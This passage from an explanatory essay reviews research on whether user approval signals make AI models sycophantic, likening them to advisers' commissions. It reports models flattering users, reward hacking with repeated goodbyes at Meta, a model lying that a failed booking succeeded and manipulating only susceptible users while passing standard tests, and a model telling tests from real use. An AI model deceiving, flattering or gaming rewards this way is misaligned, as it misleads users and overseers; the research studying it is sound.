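Preference training may still have influenced these models indirectly. Larger commercial models, which had gone through preference training themselves, wrote a sizable portion of the example answers from which the three models learned, and could have passed on a tendency to agree. Yang and colleagues could not check this, because the companies don't publish their training data. They did find that in all three models' preference data, the answers that raters or AI judges chose were on average closer to the models' internal representation of sycophancy than the ones they rejected. The bias that Shapira and colleagues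 describe seems to have been present, but it added little to what the models had already learned.

### When the person asking also gives the rating

Raters might favour an agreeing answer for two reasons. They may like its supportive tone, even if they don't share the user's belief. Or they may hold the same mistaken belief and think the agreeing answer is correct. Shapira and colleagues call the second reason self-agreement, and point out that it should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. They conjecture that training on ratings from prompt writers produces more sycophantic models than training on ratings from independent raters.

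An invented example shows how much the choice of raters could matter. Suppose people who hold a false belief prefer the agreeing answer 80% of the time, and everyone else prefers it 45% of the time. If the users who stated the belief do the rating, agreement wins 80% of comparisons. If independent raters do it and one in five shares the belief, agreement wins only 52%. If the model originally agreed 40% of the time and β = 2, training on the users' ratings produces a model that agrees about 91% of the time, while training on the independent ratings produces one that agrees about 44% of the time. For a misconception that nearly everyone holds, independent raters would make little difference.

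Approval signals most closely match commissions when the person whose judgement may need correcting also decides the reward. A client who believes that last year's best fund will win again decides whether to buy, and so whether the adviser gets paid. Similarly, a user who brings a plan to an assistant decides whether to give the reply a thumbs-up. A hired rater who compares answers to someone else's question is more like a colleague who reads the adviser's notes after the meeting. The colleague may prefer a pleasant manner, but has no attachment to the client's plan.

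If the conjecture is right, the analogy with commissions applies better to users' ratings and return visits than to the paid comparisons that many reward models are trained on.

Nobody appears to have tested the conjecture directly. The nearest evidence comes from three collections of human preferences. For each one, *From Preference Data to Personalization* reports how much more often people preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one, as a share of all comparisons. The difference was 8.6 percentage points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare models by voting on their answers. It was 10.6 points in HH-RLHF, where paid workers judged answers as if they had written the requests, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which sampled people across five countries to capture diverse values. The collections differ in their questions, raters and instructions,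 so the figures cannot isolate the effect of rating one's own conversation.

Existing data may allow a better test. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduced Community Alignment, a dataset that includes both prompts that raters wrote themselves and 2,582 prompts that each had ratings from at least ten people. Researchers could compare how strongly raters favoured agreement in the two groups. But people probably ask different things when they choose their own questions, so a cleaner experiment would have a prompt's author and several strangers rate the same answers to it.

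### Deriving a penalty for agreement

If the reward favours agreement, developers could subtract something to cancel the advantage. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that stops training from making a model more sycophantic than it was. It deducts an amount λ from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief:

corrected reward = reward − λA

The deduction multiplies the weight of each agreeing answer by e^(−βλ). After training, the odds of agreement are therefore

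p / (1 − p) × m₁ / m₀ × e^(−βλ)

The original odds were p / (1 − p). To keep them there, the other two terms must cancel, which requires

λ = (1/β) × ln(m₁ / m₀)

If corrections already carry more weight than agreeing answers, the formula gives a negative number and no penalty is needed. In the first invented example, m₁/m₀ is e^(0.49β), so the penalty λ is 0.49 at every level of pressure, which is exactly the advantage that the raters gave to agreement.

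The penalty deducts the same amount from every agreeing answer, so the reward model still scores a clear agreeing answer above a muddled one, and a clear correction above a muddled one. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the models no more sycophantic than the original, this penalty produces the one closest to what ordinary training would have produced. But it only prevents an increase, so a model that started at 40% stays at 40%. A larger deduction would lower the rate, to about 19% with λ = 1 and β = 2.

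Calculating a separate λ for every prompt would be impractical, so developers would probably use one value for all of them. That value would be too small for some prompts and too large for others.

Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, had already tried a penalty of this kind. They asked a model for feedback on poems that the user claimed to like or dislike, and measured how much the user's opinion changed the tone of the feedback. They then had a reward model choose the best of up to 32 responses. With the ordinary reward, the feedback followed the user's opinion more closely as the number of responses grew, but with the penalty it followed the opinion less closely.

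### Why the penalty needs a reliable detector

The penalty requires a detector that can judge, during training, both whether a belief is false and whether the answer agrees with it. If the detector marks a sound belief as false, training punishes the model for agreeing with someone who is right. If it misses an answer that agrees with a false belief, that answer keeps its full advantage, and training makes it more common.

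Suppose that in the first example the detector catches nine in ten agreeing answers and misses the tenth, which agrees only by implication, perhaps by helping with a bad plan without calling it good. The original model agrees openly 36% of the time, agrees by implication 4% of the time and corrects the user 60% of the time. With a penalty of 0.49 and β = 5, implied agreement rises to about 33%, and total agreement rises from 40% to 58%. Even if a harsher penalty eliminated open agreement, the model would still agree by implication about 44% of the time, more than the original 40% for both kinds of agreement combined.

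A detector also has trouble recognising flattery from a single answer, because the same words may be an honest opinion. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) ask the model again with the user's opinion removed and check whether its answer changes in substance. They used this comparison to penalise sycophancy when training three open models. After training, the models' ratings of a piece of writing depended much less on whether the user claimed to like it, even for types of writing not used in training.

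Some sensitivity to the user's opinion remained. Gaebler and colleagues attribute this partly to imprecise grading. If the grader mistakenly gives the more sycophantic of two answers the lower sycophancy score, a large penalty can favour that answer. They also selected training answers from a fixed pool, so the models had little chance to find new ways of agreeing that the grader would miss. Papadatos and Freedman's test was similarly mild, with at most 32 answers to choose from. Their detector used the reward model's internal activity, and they warn that such detectors can be brittle.

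AI graders' verdicts still differ too much to settle the question. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, the main grader matched human judgements of inappropriate agreement about 92% of the time on test examples. But when three AI graders assessed the same 28,402 answers from real preference data, any two gave the same verdict on only 71 to 78%. The strictest found inappropriate agreement in 42.1% of the answers and the most lenient in 30.6%, so a model trained against one grader could still be rated sycophantic by another.

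## Do users reward validation?

An approval signal works like a commission only if users reward undeserved validation, by rating it more highly or coming back for more of it. Training can amplify this preference only if users have it.

The claim that users reward validation goes back to a 2023 paper by Sharma, Tong and colleagues. After finding sycophancy in five assistants, they looked for a cause in HH-RLHF, a dataset of human choices between AI answers. They labelled the answers for various features, such as matching the user's beliefs, and estimated how much each feature made people more likely to prefer an answer. They also found that optimising Claude 2, an early Anthropic model, more strongly against a reward model made some kinds of sycophancy more common. But the people who chose between answers in HH-RLHF were paid workers, and later studies have looked at people whose position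 is closer to that of a client deciding whether to buy.

### Advice about personal conflicts

Cheng and colleagues first measured how often assistants validate people who are in the wrong. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only posts where forum users had voted that the writer was at fault. On average, the 11 models sided with the writer 51% of the time. They also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful actions, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a piece of work, although this figure excludes the many answers that took no clear side. On ordinary requests for advice, people endorsed the action 39% of the time and the models' rate was 48% higher. The study's main figure, that models affirm users 49% more often than people do, seems to be the average of these three gaps in percentage points (51, 47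 and 48). It can't be a relative increase, because forum users sided with the writer in none of the selected Reddit posts.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from Reddit in which the forum had sided against the writer. They read a reply that either backed or criticised their conduct, then wrote a message to the other person. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with an assistant for eight rounds. One version of the assistant validated them about as often as commercial systems do, and the other disapproved.

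People who chatted with the validating version felt 25% more in the right than those who chatted with the disapproving one, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, up to 62% and 28%. In the messages, 75% of people who received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who received validation.

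Participants nevertheless rated the validating answers 9 to 15% higher in quality. They trusted the validating assistant 6 to 9% more and rated their likelihood of returning to it 13% higher. Many described it as "objective", "fair" or "honest", so they may not have realised they were rewarding flattery. The European investors who believed their advisers were independent may have made a similar mistake. In one experiment, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Participants gave higher ratings to replies they thought a person had written, but validation raised ratings in both groups.

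These experiments compare validation with disapproval. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral reply, because participants often read neutral replies as quiet approval. Participants may therefore have been penalizing criticism more than rewarding validation. A friendlier manner would probably not have changed this, since a warm, human-like style did not significantly narrow the gap in rated quality or willingness to return. A stronger dislike of criticism than liking for validation may also explain why participants in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* and *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* did not prefer extra sycophancy. An ordinary assistant already validates people a good deal, and they may dislike losing that more than they enjoy getting more of it.

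It is also unclear how much of the validation in the live chats was undeserved, because the participants were describing real quarrels and some may have been in the right. The imagined disputes avoid this problem, but there people had to judge advice about a quarrel they never had.

### Ratings of real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated classifier to search 1.5 million real-world Claude conversations for signs that the assistant might distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. In some conversations, Claude confirmed elaborate stories of persecution. In others, it called a user's partner "toxic" or wrote romantic messages that the user appeared to send word for word. Severe cases were rare. Anthropic estimates that they occurred in roughly 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000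 for actions.

The evidence about approval comes from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than the average rated conversation. This was true for beliefs, value judgements and actions, and was consistent across subject areas.

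Only some of this approval was for validation. Claude most often risked distorting users' beliefs through sycophantic validation, but the risk to their actions usually came from complete scripts it wrote for them. Someone who likes a script may just be glad not to have to write the message. These users also tended to ask directly for a verdict or an instruction, such as "am I wrong?" or "what should I do?", and people who get what they asked for are likely to be pleased. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, so it can't show how the same person would have rated a franker reply. Anthropic also acknowledges that people who leave ratings may not be typical.

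Approval fell in some of the conversations where users appeared to have acted on what Claude told them. Some users had sent a message Claude drafted and then wrote "I regretted it instantly" or "it wasn't me". The share of thumbs-up ratings was well below average when there were signs that Claude had distorted a user's actions or value judgements, but it stayed above average when users had adopted a false belief.

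The contrast is partly a result of the method. The researchers identified these cases from remarks in the conversations, and the remarks about actions and value judgements often expressed regret, while those about beliefs included "you've opened my eyes". Conversations selected for regret will have worse ratings than those selected for gratitude. But the difference is also plausible because a user who sends a bad message may learn of the mistake from a reply within the hour, while a user with a false belief may never find out it is false. Similarly, buyers of savings-linked insurance in India might not discover for 25 years how much better they could have done.

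Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model favours the same kind of answers that users rate highly. They wrote 360 artificial conversations designed to prompt the assistant to confirm a doubtful belief or take over a decision, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 produce 32 answers to each. They then used best-of-N selection with a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Stronger selection did not much change the share of distorting answers. Training therefore doesn't have to fully reproduce users' preference for such answers, although this reward model did little to discourage them.

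The test covers more than sycophancy. In one example, a parent asks whether to give a screaming three-year-old ten more minutes of television. Both answers advise against it. The grader counted one as distorting because it gave firm instructions, and approved of the other, which added that parents know their own child best. The reward model scored the firm answer higher, and a parent dealing with a tantrum might reasonably prefer it too.

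### A cheerful assistant with worse investment advice

Users might also reward a manner that happens to come with bad advice. Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025) tested this in a laboratory study, *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* Each participant played one of three investors, such as a cautious saver who wants regular dividends, and discussed four companies' shares with an assistant built on a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. Participants then ranked the shares, and the researchers compared each ranking with an expert's ranking for the same investor.

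In one part of the study, 31 people each used an extroverted version of the assistant and a conscientious one. Their rankings matched the expert's less closely after they used the extroverted version (a correlation of 0.12, where 1 is a perfect match) than after they used the conscientious one (0.26). Yet they were more willing to use the extroverted version for such decisions, rating it 5.5 out of 7 against 4.9 for the conscientious one. They reported significantly more emotional trust in the extroverted version only when both versions had understood the investor's preferences reasonably well. With so few people, the difference between the correlations could be due to chance.

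The extroverted version used more positive language and tended to pass over serious drawbacks of the shares. It promoted the shares whatever the user thought of them, which is closer to a salesperson's enthusiasm than to sycophancy. The study is better evidence that users often can't tell good financial advice from bad, which is a different problem.

Another 29 participants compared a version that took account of the investor's preferences with one that didn't. The personalised version led to rankings closer to the expert's, with a correlation of 0.31 against 0.11, but participants rated the two almost the same for trust, usefulness and overall satisfaction. The only significant difference in ratings was for how well the assistant provided financial knowledge. In sessions where the personalised version had got the preferences wrong, the rankings were negatively correlated with the expert's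 (−0.23). People can't mark down bad advice they don't recognise, even if they would rather hear the truth. Ratings may therefore do little to discourage sycophancy on the subjects where people most need advice.

### How often people prefer agreement in training data

In these experiments, the researchers set the options people chose between. Preference data covers a much wider range of questions. *From Preference Data to Personalization*, by researchers at Meta, examined three collections of this data and found that people leaned only modestly towards the more agreeable answer. In Chatbot Arena, the two answers were equally agreeable in just over half of the pairs, so voters must have chosen between those answers for some other reason.

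Even these modest gaps overstate how much people prefer sycophancy, because users are often right. When a user made a valid factual claim, the gap was about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. The researchers therefore also counted the pairs in which only one answer agreed inappropriately. The table gives the gaps in percentage points, and a positive number means people leaned towards agreement.

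| Collection | Who chose | Any agreement | Inappropriate agreement | Any agreement, invalid moral claims only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid workers, as if they had written the requests | 10.6 | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Members of the public, using the site themselves | 8.6 | 2.0 | **23.4** |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 1.5 | 0.1 | −2.3 |

The exception is the 23.4 points for invalid claims about morality or other people. The wider category of moral claims includes a tenant's belief that a negligent landlord deserves a campaign of fake reviews. Cheng and colleagues found a preference for validation in similar disputes between the user and another person, where the user was in the wrong. The two studies therefore agree more closely than their headline figures do. Users seem to have a weak preference for agreement in general and a much stronger one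 when someone questions their conduct.

The Meta researchers suggest that the collections differ because their raters had different roles. Visitors to Chatbot Arena may choose the answer they personally like, while Community Alignment may encourage annotators to think more about values. This would fit the idea that people are most indulgent when they rate answers to their own questions. However, many Community Alignment annotators also wrote their own prompts, so writing the prompt can't by itself explain the difference.

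There are two other reasons to be cautious about the 23.4-point figure. The two answers in a Chatbot Arena pair usually come from different models, so the more agreeable answer may also have been better written. The figure also comes from one of many small categories, some with little more than 100 comparisons. If this category had only 100, with ties about as common as in the rest of Chatbot Arena, the margin of error would be roughly 13 points either way, so the true preference could be anywhere from roughly 10 to 36 points.

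How the user asks also affects whether voters reward agreement. For claims nobody could check, Chatbot Arena voters leaned towards agreement by 17.2 points when the user seemed unwilling to hear criticism and by 5.3 when the user invited it. When the claim was invalid and the user invited criticism, voters leaned slightly towards correction, by 3.5 points. Similarly, an adviser on commission gains the most from agreeing with the clients who hold their views most firmly.

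Among the public users of Chatbot Arena, the lean towards agreement rose from 7.8 points when little was at stake to 16.3 when a great deal was. Among the paid workers in HH-RLHF, it fell from 12.5 to 2.9. The people and questions differ between the collections, so this isn't a clean comparison of users with hired raters. But it is a reason not to assume that people with a real decision to make will show the hired raters' restraint when they give thumbs-up ratings.

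### Sycophancy without a reward from users

*From Preference Data to Personalization* also identified two sources of sycophancy that don't depend on user approval. One is the marking scheme that an AI judge uses in training, which produced the gap of 2.95 percentage points in the experiment on values such as supportiveness. Supportiveness had the largest effect, at almost 6 points, and the scheme for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". Among 20 values picked at random, some increased sycophancy and others reduced it. Such schemes can therefore make a model more sycophantic, but the experiment doesn't show how often they do in practice.

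The other source is personalisation, which gives the assistant information about the user along with the question. The researchers gave 14 models messages designed to elicit agreement with a false or doubtful claim. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, and it was smaller when a long conversation separated the profile from the question. A profile of somebody else made little difference. The researchers expect smaller effects in ordinary use because their artificial users had clearer preferences than real people usually reveal.

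For the comparison with commissions, the differences between models before any personalisation may be more important. Claude 4.6 Opus agreed inappropriately with about 0.2% of the messages, and Gemini 2.5 Pro with about 48%. Another Claude model wrote the messages, which may have made them easier for Claude to handle, and newer models have since replaced most of those tested. Still, companies whose users presumably have similar tastes produced assistants that behaved very differently, so users' preferences put pressure on a company but don't determine how sycophantic its assistant becomes.

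### What a small preference can do

A weak preference can still matter if a company trains heavily on it. In 10.9% of Chatbot Arena pairs, the preferred answer agreed inappropriately and the rejected one did not. The reverse was true in 8.8%. So when only one answer was sycophantic, it won about 55% of the time. The same calculation gives 58% for HH-RLHF and just over 50% for Community Alignment.

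The next table applies the idealised training formula to these win rates, for a model that initially agrees with false beliefs 40% of the time.

| Source of the preference | Sycophantic answer wins | Agreement at β = 2 | Agreement at β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 58% | 56% | 77% |
| Chatbot Arena | 55% | 51% | 66% |
| Community Alignment | 50% | 41% | 42% |

These are illustrations rather than forecasts, because they assume that the answers differ only in whether they agree with the user, and the three open models that Yang and colleagues examined changed much less during preference training. But they show why a gap of two percentage points could be harmful, and why it matters whose preferences a company collects. Training on the Community Alignment choices would leave the model almost unchanged.

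Users usually give a thumbs-up before acting on the advice, much as advisers earn a commission on the day of the sale. Later ratings can be harsher, as the users who regretted sending Claude's messages show, but a company learns of the regret only if the user comes back and says so. Retention might reflect some of that regret, if disappointed users leave. But using it as a signal might also reward sycophancy further, since people who have adopted a false belief may stay with the assistant that confirmed it.

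None of these studies followed people to see whether validation made them return. The closest evidence is what participants in Cheng and colleagues' study said they would do. A return visit is the nearest equivalent to an adviser's sale, and the companies that run assistants are best placed to measure it.

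## What happened when companies trained or chose models on users' reactions?

A company can train a model directly on ratings because each rating belongs to one answer. Return visits are harder to train on because they may come weeks after a conversation, and nobody can tell which answer brought the user back. They are therefore more useful for choosing between finished versions of a model. Engagement is harder to train on than ratings but easier than return visits, since a company can see whether the user replied to an answer or left.

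### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

According to The Decoder, OpenAI's researchers showed ChatGPT users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained updates to GPT-4o on the users' preferences. The update of 25 April 2025 added a separate reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included newer data and changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations.

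OpenAI judged that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened its primary reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a correction scores 0.6 higher than an agreeing answer on the primary reward, but 1.0 lower on the ratings reward. If the primary reward has 90% of the weight, the correction scores 0.44 higher overall. If it has 60%, the agreeing answer scores 0.04 higher. Under the idealised training formula at β = 5, a model that originally agreed with false beliefs 40% of the time would end up agreeing 7% of the time with the first mix and 45% with the second, even though users like agreement equally in both cases.

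The update did well in OpenAI's tests on fixed sets of prompts, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. But OpenAI's checks before release did not include a test for sycophancy. Its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022, according to *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

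According to OpenAI, a few of the people who tested the model by hand said it "felt" slightly off, and some worried more about its tone and style than about sycophancy. But employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found the model too eager to prolong conversations and flatter users, and had opened a discussion channel about its sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive signals from users.

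The public reaction was very different from the A/B test results. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI first changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, and then restored an earlier version of the model. Both the A/B test and the complaints may have been accurate. The test averaged over many ordinary exchanges, where a little more warmth is pleasant, while the complaints came from the most vocal users, who could pick out the worst examples.

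OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. In a shorter statement published a few days earlier, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also report that OpenAI's teams traced the problem to giving too much weight to exchanges that users liked. None of these accounts compares the update with an otherwise identical version trained without the ratings reward, so it is unknown how much that reward contributed.

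The version OpenAI restored dated from late March and was one of "the last couple of" updates that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had called too sycophantic. This makes the cause harder to identify, because the ratings reward that OpenAI added in April can't explain a problem that already existed in March. The earlier problem might have come from other approval signals, such as users' choices between pairs of answers, or from the example answers used earlier in training, which seem to account for most of the sycophancy in the open models that Yang and colleagues examined.

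OpenAI kept the March version because it was better at maths, science and coding than earlier versions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Individual cases like these can't show how much approval signals contributed to the crises.

### Hearts at Meta

Meta published a cleaner comparison in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025). Han, Chen and colleagues trained three versions of a model that differed only in the weight given to one approval signal, a heart that users of the company's assistant, Meta AI, can attach to a message. Users give a heart to about one message in a thousand.

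The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which answers would get a heart. They combined its scores with rewards for helpfulness and safety, weighted 0.7 and 0.3 in all three versions. Then they randomly assigned users to the versions and collected at least a million prompts for each.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
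|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | **+28%** | **−16%** | 2.8% |

Training on hearts increased the number of hearts users gave, and the gain was larger when hearts had more weight in training. The version with the heaviest weight received about 1,280 hearts per million messages instead of 1,000. The smaller gain of 9.7% is uncertain, with a margin of error from under 1% to about 19%. That range may be too narrow because the calculation treats every message as independent, even though one enthusiastic user can leave many hearts.

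The models became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. They also began saying goodbye too often. Users tend to leave a heart at the end of a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. In one example, a user greets the assistant, which replies that it was nice chatting and wishes them a wonderful day. This is reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score highly without doing what its developers wanted.

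Han and colleagues measured tone but did not test whether the models agreed with mistaken users. Their closest finding to sycophancy concerned refusals. Users rarely give a heart to an answer that turns down their request, so the reward model sometimes penalised justified refusals. Filtering the training data helped only a little, and the researchers relied on the separate safety reward to compensate. The reward model may also penalise corrections, since they too deny users something they wanted.

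The largest gains in hearts came in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship. These overlap with the personal subjects where Cheng and colleagues found that people prefer validation. But people may also enjoy warmth more when they're chatting about a break-up than when they're asking about spreadsheets.

Meta chose hearts partly because they were associated with retention. When a user's "heart emoji ratio" on the first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of the user being active in the second week were 8% higher. If that ratio means hearts per message, 10 points is a very large difference, since only one message in a thousand gets a heart. The extra hearts in the most strongly trained version would then raise the odds of retention by only about 0.02%, even if hearts themselves made people stay. More likely, people who enjoy the assistant both leave hearts and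 come back. In that case, a heart is a sign of a satisfied user, but training a model to collect hearts may not satisfy many more users.

### Conversation length at Chai

Chai Research rewarded engagement more directly in its app, where people talk to chatbots playing friends, mentors or fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on labels taken automatically from the app's conversations. In the simplest scheme, an answer counted as engaging if the user sent another message after it. Other schemes used star ratings or whether the user pressed a button to get a different answer.

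Chai then used best-of-N selection, in which the chatbot generates several answers and users see the one a reward model scores as most engaging. This made conversations up to 70% longer than with the same chatbot without a reward model, and increased retention by more than 30%. The reward models improved with more data. One trained on 24 million examples lengthened conversations by about 50%, although part of that gain came from giving the reward model more of each conversation as input.

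Irvine and colleagues regarded retention as the measure that companies ultimately want to improve, but testing it took thirty days and at least 10,000 new users in each group. They could test conversation length in about twelve hours, so they used it to screen reward models and ran the retention test only on those that beat the previous best.

Chai's simplest labels mark the last answer in every conversation as a failure, even if the user left because they had what they wanted. Meta's heart reactions made goodbyes more common. Two approval signals can therefore push a model in opposite directions. Rewarding engagement doesn't always favour agreement, because a question or a provocative remark can keep someone talking as effectively as flattery.

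Irvine and colleagues did not measure whether the chosen answers were more agreeable, and people used the app for entertainment rather than advice. The study is therefore weak evidence about sycophancy, but good evidence that selecting for engagement can substantially change how people use a chatbot.

Chai's system was also more like a commission than most training on approval signals is. The reward model only chose between answers and left the chatbot unchanged, so the company could have switched off the reward model and returned to the old behaviour immediately. Chai planned to train the chatbot itself on the reward model's scores, which would have removed that advantage.

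### Return visits at OpenAI

In early 2023, OpenAI hired an audience measurement company to track how often people used ChatGPT. Nick Turley, who later became head of ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the decision was controversial among staff who cared more about impressive research than popularity. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure of success.

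OpenAI's engineers made many versions of the April update and narrowed them down to a handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. They then tried these on users. Four employees said that one version stood out because people preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI released this version and then withdrew it.

Choosing the best of a handful of versions puts much less optimization pressure on a model than thousands of training steps, so it probably didn't create the sycophancy, but it helped a sycophantic version reach the public. Similarly, a financial firm that promoted the advisers who kept the most clients could end up promoting flatterers without telling anyone to flatter, as long as some advisers already did and clients stayed with them.

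The employees' account of OpenAI's test adds to the findings of Cheng and colleagues because users actually came back more often, whereas participants in the Cheng study only said how likely they were to return to a validating assistant. However, the engineers had also worked on science, coding and memory, so users may have returned for those improvements rather than the flattery. The report gives no figure for the increase in return visits.

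OpenAI treats return visits as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. But when it and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recruited 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Frequent use is therefore poor evidence that someone is benefiting. The study doesn't prove that heavy use caused harm, because people who are already lonely or distressed may use an assistant more.

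### Training on susceptible users

Averages can also hide a model that flatters only the people who reward it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues showed how this could happen in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, with other language models playing the users. In each round, they collected conversations with the latest version and trained it on the best- and worst-rated ones.

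The model had already gone through safety training, yet it learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds. In conversations resembling therapy, it encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or steal. In another test, the model tried to book a ticket with a tool that returned an error the user couldn't see. It learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, because users gave worse ratings when it admitted the error.

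At first, every simulated user in these tests rewarded bad answers. The researchers then changed the therapy conversations so that only 2% of users did. Background descriptions implied that these users were gullible or overdependent and that the others were independent. The model learned to encourage harmful plans from the 2% while behaving appropriately with everyone else. It still did this when the descriptions did not reveal that the 2% were gullible.

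The idealised formula helps explain why such a small group can matter. It applies to each prompt separately, so the group's size makes no difference as long as the model can recognise its members. Suppose susceptible users prefer agreement with a false belief 90% of the time and everyone else prefers it 30% of the time. At β = 2, a model that started out agreeing 40% of the time would end up agreeing with susceptible users 98% of the time and with everyone else 11% of the time. If susceptible users make up 2% of all users, the average rate of agreement is about 13%. A company that looked only at this average would think training had greatly reduced sycophancy.

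Williams and colleagues found a similar problem with standard tests. Their trained models often scored no worse for sycophancy or toxicity than before training, and the differences in scores disappeared when only 2% of users were susceptible. Safety examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data, but they did improve the test scores.

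The researchers also had another AI model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking test the model switched from lying about the booking to discouraging the user from making one, for example by raising doubts about the weather at the destination. A penalty for agreement can fail similarly if its detector misses implied agreement.

These experiments are closer to a worst case than a forecast, because the researchers designed the users' reactions and trained the models until the ratings stopped improving. Meta kept separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, and treated the repeated goodbyes as a limit on how strongly to train on hearts. OpenAI's primary reward had a similar role until the April changes weakened it.

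It is also unclear how many real people would reward such harmful answers. Hill and Valentino-DeVries cite estimates that 5 to 15% of the population may be prone to delusional thinking, but those people would not necessarily give a thumbs-up to an answer that encouraged them to steal. Williams and colleagues did get similar results with larger models of up to 27 billion parameters, so the effect isn't limited to one small model.

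Later research supports parts of this account with more realistic evidence. Sharma, McCain and colleagues found that real users sometimes approve of answers that may distort their beliefs. *From Preference Data to Personalization* showed, with user profiles, that commercial models respond to cues about the person they are talking to. Han and colleagues trained on real users' reactions, but broke down their results by type of conversation rather than type of user. None of these studies trained a model on real reactions and then compared its treatment of susceptible people with its treatment of everyone else.

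### Promises and lower scores

OpenAI says it doesn't measure ChatGPT's success by time spent. In August 2025 it began showing reminders to take a break during long sessions, which a company trying to maximise time spent would have little reason to do. But according to a column in Advisor Perspectives (2026), OpenAI's pledge not to optimise for time spent is harder to keep than its other promises about advertising and personal data.

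The pledge doesn't cover return visits. In October 2025, Turley told OpenAI's staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that its new, safer model wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that included a goal to increase daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI could meet that goal by making ChatGPT faster or more useful, so the memo doesn't show that the company went back to rewarding flattery. But someone who opens ChatGPT every day for two minutes of reassurance counts towards the goal while adding little to time spent.

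Sycophancy scores are stronger evidence that companies can resist the pressure. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model in August 2025. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, a page that collects benchmark results, lists a score of 14.5 for GPT-4o, 5.2 for the main GPT-5 model and 4 for the version that reasons at length before answering. Lower scores mean less sycophancy. Anthropic reports that its later model Claude Sonnet 5 is also markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, although it is slightly more often a "wet blanket", meaning too discouraging, dismissive or moralising.

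OpenAI and Anthropic made these improvements while competing for users, so approval signals do not inevitably make models more sycophantic. The scores are weaker evidence of how much sycophancy has fallen in ordinary use, because each company compared its own models and a general test can miss sycophancy towards a small group. Anthropic also found that Claude Sonnet 5 can largely distinguish tests from real use, although this has so far had only modest effects on its behaviour.

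Reducing sycophancy also displeased some users. After the release of GPT-5, some complained that it was colder and said they felt they had lost a friend. By October, OpenAI was letting people choose a personality for ChatGPT, including "friendly" and "candid". Protests had saved GPT-4o from retirement once, but OpenAI later announced that it would withdraw the model in February 2026. By then, Fortune (2026) reports, only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used it every day, so OpenAI was overruling only a small number of users who loved an agreeable model.

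In June 2026, 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI's records on subjects including sycophancy and user retention, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). A subpoena is not a finding of wrongdoing, but if the records include A/B tests of more and less sycophantic versions, outsiders may eventually learn how many return visits OpenAI loses by making ChatGPT less agreeable.

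## What follows if the assistant has no product to sell and draws no pay?

A company that depends on return visits has a reason to make its assistant agreeable. But unlike a firm that sells annuities, it gains nothing when a user picks one investment over another, and the assistant gains nothing whatever the user does. These two differences are the most basic objections to comparing approval signals with commissions.

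### Four clients under two incentives

The four kinds of client in the Boston audit study offer a way to test the first objection. The table shows what each incentive would encourage if nothing else shaped the advice. Bold marks advice that is clearly bad for the client.

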